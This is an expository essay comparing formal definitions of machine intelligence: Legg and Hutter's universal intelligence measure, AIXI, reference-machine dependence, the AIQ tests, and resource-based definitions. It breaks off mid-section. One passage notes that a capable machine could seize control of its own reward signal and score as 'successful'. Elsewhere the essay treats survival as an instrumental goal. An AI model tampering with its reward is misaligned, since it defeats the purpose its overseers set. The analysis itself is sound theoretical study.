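# Definitions of Machine Intelligence and the Goals They Assume

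## What a definition of machine intelligence has to do

Machine intelligence is the ability of a program, robot or other artificial system to do the kinds of things people call each other clever for, such as solving problems, learning, planning and coping with situations it wasn't prepared for. Researchers have looked for a more exact definition since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, but they have not agreed on one. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, with 18 from reference works and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many of them define intelligence as doing well at something, which presupposes a goal. The definitions differ on where that goal comes from and whether it includes the system's own survival.

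This disagreement causes practical problems. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers who mean different things by AI have little chance of agreeing on benchmarks or milestones. Even a single project can fail when some of its design decisions are based on one idea of intelligence and others on an incompatible one.

### Why human words and tests do not carry over

An IQ score is a position within a group, which limits its use as a ready-made measure of machine intelligence. Psychologists scale the results so that the average person scores 100, and the number gives someone's distance from that average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, want an absolute measure instead, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole spread shifts as technology improves. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*,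 similarly argues that a rise in score from 50 to 55 might be a big step for an AI system even though it looks small among humans.

A more serious difficulty is that IQ tests rely on a correlation between people's abilities that may not hold in machines. Someone who does well on one kind of puzzle tends to do well on others, so a few puzzles can indicate a much wider range of abilities. Legg and Hutter describe a computer that has only separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Chen notes that researchers have built programs solely for IQ problems. A system's training data may also contain material close to the test questions.

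Ordinary words are hard to apply to machines too. Memory span and mental arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. The word "memory" also means something different for a computer, because an engineer can add more of it, which nobody can do for a person.

Psychologists who study animals faced a version of this problem earlier. They cannot tell a rat what they want it to do, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing and let it work out the task. Legg and Hutter use the same method for machines, because a general definition should not assume that the machine understands language. They concede that the method has a known flaw. When an animal fails, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it is bad at the task or has not discovered what the task is.

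### Definition and test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, which makes the definition and the test the same thing. Legg and Hutter argue for keeping them separate, using randomness as an example. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no significant regularity, which means it can't be compressed much. No procedure can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run many tests and accept sequences that pass. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the concept cleanly and keep improving the tests.

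The argument has merit, but mathematicians already had a clear idea of what randomness is, whereas the nature of intelligence is in dispute. Some respectable concepts also consist of little more than a test. Brun (2016) gives the example of mineral hardness, which mineralogists define by which mineral scratches which. That may work because minerals, unlike AI systems, have no developers who want them to score well. Developers' interest in high scores is the better reason to keep the definition of intelligence separate from whatever test is in use.

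The Turing test can pass or fail a candidate for reasons other than intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if judges who converse with it by teletype cannot tell it from a person. A machine can improve its chances by faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter report that at least one human has failed the test, because a judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

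### Carnap's four criteria

A second distinction is between dictionary definitions and working definitions. A dictionary definition records how people use a word, while a working definition proposes how to use it in order to guide research. Wang remarks that a dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since AI is what AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a submission belongs in the journal. But it would lead to chaos as the aim of a research project, because AI researchers have been doing many unrelated things.

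If a working definition is a proposal, it is neither true nor false and has to be judged by some other standard. Wang and Chen both take their standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who needed an exact concept of probability for his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* works through a familiar example, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet". The new definition dropped Pluto and kept the other eight accepted planets, and in return astronomers could tell which newly found bodies counted. Carnap set four requirements for such a replacement.

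*Similarity* means that the new concept should serve in most cases where people used the old one, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences". Zoologists, for example, improved biology when they stopped classing whales as fish. Wang says a definition of intelligence has to cover a normal human being, must not exclude non-humans by its wording, and should not be so broad that a program for sorting lists qualifies. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact but unrelated to intelligence.

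A definition should be exact, leaving as little room as possible for different readings. Wang therefore rules out definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those terms are defined first, which is no easier than defining intelligence. He adds that using a formula does not by itself make a definition exact. The axioms of probability are precise, but people still disagree about what they mean when applied to the world. Chen also asks that each term mean the same thing for humans and machines, which "memory" does not.

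*Fruitfulness.* Carnap called a concept fruitful if scientists can use it to state many general laws. For Wang, a fruitful definition tells an engineer which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen asks whether researchers can test for intelligence as defined with reasonable resources, and whether a system that does better on the test also does better in similar real situations. A definition could easily do well by Wang's standard and badly by Chen's, or the reverse.

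*Simplicity.* This comes last. Carnap used it to choose between concepts that are about equally good in other respects.

The criteria can conflict. The speed at which someone solves a thousand equations is a simple and exact measure, but it is far from what people mean by intelligence. Wang admits that the final choice is a weighted sum with subjective weights, and Chen asks only that a definition not fall badly short on any of the four criteria. Unsurprisingly, they apply the same list and reach different definitions. Wang's is about adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, while Chen's is about predicting the future and benefiting from the prediction.

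Peter Strawson objected to this procedure, arguing that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when it is removed. Strawson's worry has some force for intelligence, because people who ask about it are largely interested in the everyday concept, and a definition that drifts too far from that concept won't answer their question. Carnap also found that scholars who disagreed about probability were often defining two different things: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the frequency of an event in the long run. People who disagree about intelligence may also be defining different things. Asked whether a young child is as intelligent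 as an adult, one person will think of how fast the child learns and another of what the child can do today.

Carnap's view also implies that no single explication is the correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. The claim that survival belongs in the concept of intelligence is then a proposal like the others, to be judged by its gains on the four criteria and its drawbacks.

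### A game with two coins

Comparing definitions exactly requires a common vocabulary, and most of the formal work takes it from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter introduce this vocabulary with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. Then the game repeats with two new coins.

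The player is the agent, a system that receives percepts and chooses actions. Its actions are the three guesses. The environment is everything else, including the coins and the person who tosses them and pays out. After each guess, the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (how many heads there were) and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. The reward is 1 for a dollar and 0 for nothing.

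The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The environment moves first, so the game produces a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The agent chooses its actions by a policy π, where π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁…oₖrₖ) is the probability of action aₖ given the history so far. The environment μ likewise gives the probability of each possible next percept given the history. If the coins are fair and the agent guesses 1, μ gives probability 1/2 to "one head, reward 1" and 1/4 each to "no heads, reward 0" and "two heads, reward 0".

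How good a policy is depends on the coins. If both land heads with probability p, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are (1−p)², 2p(1−p) and p², which gives these average winnings per round:

| Guess | Fair coins (p = 0.5) | Biased coins (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 25 cents | 4 cents |
| 1 head | 50 cents | 32 cents |
| 2 heads | 25 cents | 64 cents |

Always guessing 1 is the best policy for fair coins, but with the biased pair it earns only half of what the player could have earned. Guessing 2 becomes the best choice once p exceeds 2/3. A player who counts the heads and changes the guess when the bias shows will, after some early losses, do nearly as well as possible with either pair. This ability to adapt is a small example of what many authors mean by intelligence.

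Guessing correctly is the agent's goal only because the agent is paid for it. If the person with the coins paid for wrong guesses instead, the best choice with fair coins would be 0 or 2, either of which would win three times in four, and the agent would have a new goal even though nothing in the agent had changed. Legg and Hutter let the environment set the goal because a goal built into the agent would limit each agent to that one goal. In a narrow sense the agent still has a single fixed goal, to collect reward, but the environment determines what it must do to collect it.

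They acknowledge that this setup is artificial. Rewards do not come from the universe, and people judge internally that a burn is bad. But if an agent had full control over its own reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggest that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues the reward, but they leave this system inside the environment for convenience.

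A goal can also be specified by a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to outcomes or whole histories, whether or not any reward signal arrives. Suppose the game breaks and pays a dollar every round regardless of the guess. All guesses are now equally good for an agent that maximises reward, but an agent whose utility function counts correct guesses still has a reason to guess 1.

### Whose goal it is

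Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", without saying who poses the problems or for whom they are hard. Ben Goertzel's definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", allows any complex goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon seem to go further by referring to the system's own ends. They describe behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adaptive to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. But this wording applies equally to a person with ambitions and to a chess program, whose ends are its own only in the sense that a programmer put them there.

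Legg and Hutter deliberately left the goal unspecified. They write that success implies some objective, but that the definitions of human intelligence they built on do not specify it because people's goals vary. They considered a definition without a goal, but argued that although an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. A few of the definitions they collected omit the goal. One from 1921 equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, and they respond by asking whether a library is intelligent.

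So a goal there must nearly always be, and a definition can treat it in different ways. Its goal structure is the set of answers to four questions:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Is there one goal, or are there many?
3. Can the goal change?
4. Does it include the system's survival?

These questions are easy to answer for the coin game. Whoever pays out sets the goal. There is only one goal, and it stays the same as long as the payment rule does. Survival is irrelevant because no guess can end the game.

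The collected definitions differ widely on who sets the goal. The psychologist Robert Sternberg speaks of success in "whatever it is you want to attain", which leaves the goal to the individual. Howard Gardner speaks of problems and products that a culture values. In Hideyuki Nakashima's view, no one sets the standard beforehand, and the system acquires it as it processes information. In engineering, the customer decides. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2026) assumes that a user, human or machine, defines the tasks the system carries out.

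The second and third questions are easy to confuse. James Albus wrote of subgoals that support "the system's ultimate goal", so his system may have any number of aims but pursue only one for its own sake. David Poole and his co-authors, by contrast, ask that an agent be flexible to "changing goals". The coin player fits either description, depending on whether one looks at the dollars or the guesses that earn them, so one has to ask at both levels.

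Most of the collected definitions don't mention survival. Two exceptions are Kevin Warwick's, "the mental ability to sustain successful life", and Anne Anastasi's, which includes the abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture. In discussing how to validate tests on animals, Legg and Hutter note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. This is an objection to using survival as the only measure, but a much weaker objection to including it as one requirement among several. A definition that doesn't mention survival may still require it. Under Goertzel's, for example, a system pursuing a complex goal in a place that can destroy it has to survive long enough to achieve that goal, which makes survival an instrumental goal. Whether survival should also count as a final goal, pursued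 for its own sake, is a separate question.

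## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter condense what the expert definitions have in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter paper, explains how they arrived at it. Nearly all the psychologists' definitions describe an agent that interacts with an environment and can succeed there, which implies that it has a goal. They also stress learning and adapting, which an agent needs only if it meets situations that nobody could fully anticipate, so skill in a single known environment is not enough.

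To turn this definition into a number, Legg and Hutter have to decide what counts as success in an environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each one.

### Success in one environment

An agent succeeds by collecting reward, but which of two agents has collected more can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how much the judge values later rewards.

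Reinforcement learning researchers usually handle this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward i rounds ahead by γ^i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.42 in ten rounds and about 0.004 in a hundred. An agent that values rewards this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter find this unacceptable in a general definition, because for every planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition of intelligence, and each value of γ would give a different one.

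Their solution is to put the limit on the environment. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then the expected sum of its rewards:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here E is the average over all the ways the interaction between π and μ might go. The coin game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round for ever. A version that pays 2^(−k) dollars for a correct guess in round k satisfies it, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. In that version, with fair coins, always guessing one head has a value of 1/2 and always guessing no heads has a value of 1/4. The shrinking payments still give early success more weight, but this weighting is now part of one particular environment, and other environments spread their rewards differently.

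### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter want the widest possible range of environments, because they see flexibility as a main difference between people and the AI systems of their time. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

Legg and Hutter require the environment to be computable, which means that a program can work out the probability of each possible next percept from the history so far. Without this requirement, the class would contain every probability distribution over percepts. Most of these have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Games of chance qualify because the requirement applies only to the probabilities. A program can compute that each outcome of a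 coin toss has a probability of 1/2, even though no program can generate a typical sequence of tosses.

Some critics think this assumption is too strong, since the universe itself might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that is incomputable in this sense. They add that even if physicists found one, a computable approximation would remain extremely accurate over a huge range of situations. That answer seems good enough for a definition meant to compare machines.

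### Why simpler environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter need a principle for weighting them. They base it on the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, since at any moment many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the fifth number. People prefer 10 because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should choose the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it on average.

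Legg and Hutter say "on average" because Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. Any intelligent player would say yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

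Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. To apply K to environments, they number all the computable ones by a fixed method and take the complexity of each environment's number.

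Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, although people often think of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. A very complex environment can be very easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a rich web of relationships between actions and observations, where doing nothing is a perfect policy because the reward is always the maximum. Go, by contrast, has a short list of rules but no short recipe for playing well. Difficulty depends on how complex the simplest good solution is, whereas Occam's razor compares hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including the parts that have no effect on reward. If the aim is to reward agents for using the razor, the weights have to follow the complexity of the environment.

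The weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program length halves it. This is because a bit has two possible states, so choosing each bit by coin toss produces a given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). Legg and Hutter use a type of machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.

### The formula and how it ranks agents

With E now standing for the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

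Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

V represents the ability to achieve goals, E represents the wide range of environments, and 2^(−K) represents Occam's razor. The score lies between 0 and 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the score does not depend on how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of correct actions would score as well as an ingenious program.

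Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems fairly obvious. An agent that acts at random fails to exploit even the simplest regularity, so they rank it lowest among agents that are not actively trying to do badly. It still receives some reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does. Deep Blue has a very high V in the chess environment, but its universal intelligence is very low because that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue, which can only play chess, does poorly in all the others.

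A simple learner does better than either. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the most promising action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it finds something to exploit in almost every environment, including the simple ones with the largest weights. If its table covers the last two rounds, it can also learn that an environment rewards alternating between two actions, which the basic version cannot.

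Planning ahead raises the score again, and Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but it lets the agent slide down in the next round, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, and one that alternates between climbing and sliding receives 1/3. A learner that looks only at the next reward will rest, except when it climbs by chance.

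These rankings are based more on plausibility than on proof. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher, and they do not know where a human would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity in bits. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the history so far in that environment, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the resulting weights. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/8. AIXI initially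 favours the simpler one by four to one. If the observed history has a probability of 1/16 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, the products are 1/32 and 1/8, so AIXI now favours the more complex one by four to one.

No agent can beat AIXI on this measure because AIXI is by definition the agent that does best in a single environment, ξ, which is the weighted mixture of all the others. The 2006 paper shows that Υ(π) equals the value of π in ξ. Legg and Hutter also say that they derived Υ from an older ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

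Nobody can build AIXI, because K is not computable, and even if K were known the calculation would take far too long, so AIXI serves as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison is therefore between AIXI and a language model's architecture and training method, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A more specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer, may well do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage appears only as the set of tasks becomes broader.

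### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, just as a program that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. In the same two environments, with weights of 0.5 and 0.125, an agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. On another reference machine, the second environment might have the shorter program. The weights would then swap, and the same agent would score 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1625.

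| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward in the second environment | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score with weights 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.4625 | 0.2625 |
| Score with weights 0.125 and 0.5 | 0.1625 | 0.4875 |

Although the agents and environments are the same in both cases, A is much more intelligent than B on one machine, and B is three times as intelligent as A on the other.

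Legg and Hutter were aware of the problem. Their first reply is that any universal machine can run any other's programs if it has a translator. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to the complexity of anything, and so changes the weights by a factor of at most 2^c. But in the example, the complexities change by only two bits, and the resulting factor of four in the weights is enough to reverse the order. A 100-bit translator would allow a factor of 2^100.

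Such factors matter little in other parts of the theory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For example, an ideal predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and using a different machine adds only a fixed number more, which hardly matter once the sequence is long enough. An agent that acts is worse off than a predictor, which sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. The agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and it cannot undo some of them.

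Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. They use a discount factor and a slightly larger class of environments, but neither affects the point. Their main construction is a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent deviates, this environment sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The remaining weight, about ε, goes to ξ.

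With ε = 0.01, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099 to AIXI, because it expects disobedience to lead to hell with a probability of about 99 per cent. Obeying is worth more as long as the policy has an expected reward above 0.01. So AIXI obeys, and it never finds out that hell does not exist, because the threatening environment looks identical to the ordinary one to an agent that obeys. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

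A second construction applies to an agent with a lifetime of m rounds. The machine uses the first m bits of every program to scramble the agent's actions. Because those bits could be anything, the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, and all policies are equally good.

Universal intelligence scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. An AIXI built on a normal machine can score just as low if the measure uses the bad machine. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

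Another of their results applies to ordinary agents as well. For any policy, they can construct an environment that rewards one particular choice the policy makes and punishes every other choice. It follows that if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some weights rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. They add that the theorem Legg and Hutter had cited in AIXI's favour, that it reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can, does not apply to the full class of computable environments.

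The most common reply is that these machines are contrived, and that a simple, natural one would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though they conceded in their 2006 paper that it could matter for agents less complex than the machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify the best machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

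Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine comes close to passing. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the standard machine can imitate it with a fairly short program if the dogma is simple. The requirement also assumes we already have a standard machine, which is what was missing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds only a constraint on the search, that a class of machines with special merits for induction could not allow arbitrary weights.

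A more promising reply is to choose the machine for a purpose. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour those with logical rules. If researchers want agents that cope with the real world, they could use a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) similarly proposes measuring complexity relative to a body of world knowledge. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag and Hutter start from one machine and construct others on which programs with high utility are short. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", either by excluding the rest, which would invalidate many of AIXI's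 guarantees, or by giving them less weight.

Legg and Veness also argue that very powerful agents will score well on any machine if they can train on samples before the test. Leike and Hutter's results do not rule this out, because their AIXI is not trained beforehand. But an agent trained this way has adapted to one machine, and its score still depends on that machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. One could accept that view, keep the sum, and choose the weights on other grounds. The purposeful replies lead to a similar position. They preserve a family of measures, one for each machine, and anyone who uses one must justify the choice by the measure's purpose. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid this by basing the definition on computation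 alone.

### The no-free-lunch objection

According to Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, all methods do equally well on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. Suppose an agent has seen two zeros and has to predict the next digit. The sequences 000 and 001 are both possible, and if they count equally, any guess is right half the time. The same goes for longer sequences. Edmonds argued from this that universal intelligence is impossible, since no agent could be better than another overall.

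Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all environments have equal weight, while their measure gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A long run of zeros has a shorter program than most sequences that break the run at an arbitrary point, so it counts for more, and an agent that expects the run to continue benefits. This answers the objection as Edmonds put it. But it also means that one agent can outscore another only because some environments count more than others, and the choice of reference machine determines which ones.

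Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more general theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, though they knew of none. They add that if people exceeded such a limit, it would prove that something in human thinking is incomputable.

### Attempts to measure it

Nobody can compute K, so the definition cannot be used directly as a test. In 2011, Legg and Veness worked around this with the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that generates environments from programs made of random bits. A program of n bits appears with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs appear more often and nobody has to calculate weights. A plain average of the agent's rewards over the sampled programs estimates its score.

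Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90 per cent stayed within the limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determined whether the rewards' signs were reversed, so an agent acting at random averages zero.

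They tested six kinds of agent. Random acted at random, and Freq tracked the average reward of each action while ignoring all observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation: Q(0), the more general Q(λ), and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in this order, from Random to MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter runs, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving it more time to search for good actions consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

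Legg and Veness also hoped to learn from the experiment how much the choice of machine matters. They changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and swapped the order of reward and observation, and the results stayed much the same. They present this as a single data point, though an encouraging one, since BF was the first machine they tried. The evidence is also weak because several of the agents are refinements of simpler ones on the list, so they would probably rank in this order on most reasonable machines. Reversals are more likely between agents with different strengths, like A and B in the table above, and the experiment included few such pairs.

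The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, is an older test related to the measure. It asks test-takers to complete letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j", graded by a computable form of complexity that accounts for running time. People have taken it with plausible results. But according to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required more than two trillion program runs, and the test leaves out exploration because test-takers only have to predict. Another group tested people and algorithms in small random environments of three to nine states, where people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) also compares AI algorithms with humans.

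Later authors have mostly kept the idea but dropped the infinite sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which is about energy efficiency, replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This makes the score easy to compute, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) returns to the C-test and uses a large language model as the reference.

Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the measure "is not literal". They use it to picture intelligence as a continuum from a system at roughly the median human level, through one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, to AIXI. They define the first two points by human performance and do not calculate a score for either.

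### What the measure assumes about goals

As in the coin game, every agent in the formula always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it. The sum includes environments that reward winning at chess and others that reward losing. Goals can also change over time, since an environment may reward one action during the first thousand rounds and another afterwards. Survival counts only through its effect on reward. If a wrong move permanently ends all rewards, an agent that avoids it will score higher in that environment.

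The weights also favor goals that take few bits to state, an effect that Legg and Hutter do not discuss. The environment's program includes the rule for rewards, so 2^(−K) applies to goals as well as to worlds. Occam's razor is a sensible guide to what an agent should believe about its surroundings, but it is much harder to see why goals with short descriptions should matter more. Many things that people want from an intelligent system, such as a readable novel or a safe operation, would take a great many bits to specify.

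Legg and Hutter admit that a separate goal system would be more accurate, and it could help here. The formula would then run over pairs of a world and a goal, with a weight for each, and one could keep Occam's razor for worlds while choosing the goals on other grounds. The bound on total reward would also be less strange, because it would belong to the goal system rather than being a rule that the universe has to obey. When the goal system is part of the environment, the formula can represent the same world with a different goal only as a different environment.

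The formula also supports their warning that an agent in full control of its own reward would make the framework "meaningless". Such an agent could give itself a total reward of 1 in every environment. Its score would then be the sum of all the weights, which is more than AIXI can reach, because some environments give AIXI no reward whatever it does. Every agent with this power could get the same top score, however limited its other abilities. The definition therefore works only if the source of reward is beyond the agent's control. The formula assumes this, but a capable machine in the real world might find a way to interfere with its own reward signal, and the measure would count whatever reward it collected as success.

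## Intelligence as results for resources spent

Universal intelligence does not account for the computation used, but another group of definitions does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Legg and Hutter quote, calls intelligence "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". In *What is intelligence?*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2011) similarly defines it as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources." He includes the limit because many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. Given enough time, a program could prove any provable theorem by brute force, listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force.

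### The ten-billion-dollar argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea further in a series of essays in 2008. In one of them, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences. "Efficient" means doing so with few resources, and "cross-domain" means being able to do it in many kinds of situation. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) uses the same phrase to explain general intelligence.

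Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, restates the definition in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. He starts from Legg and Hutter's view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would let him achieve far more goals in far more environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. He concludes that we should measure intelligence by dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. The economist Robin Hanson had already pointed out, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals.

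This is a good argument against Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, but it doesn't affect their formula. The formula scores an agent across a fixed list of environments, and an agent's bank balance is part of the environment. The gift puts Muehlhauser in an easier environment without changing how he would act in any of the others, so his score stays the same. The example supports comparing agents that have the same outside resources, much as an exam gives every candidate the same time and calculator. Dividing results by resources needs a separate justification.

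### Optimization power in bits

Anyone who wants to divide by resources first needs a number to divide. Average utility won't do, according to Yudkowsky, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so the averages of two systems with different goals cannot be compared. He therefore uses only the order in which a system ranks the possible outcomes. His essay *Optimization* explains the method: count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

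optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

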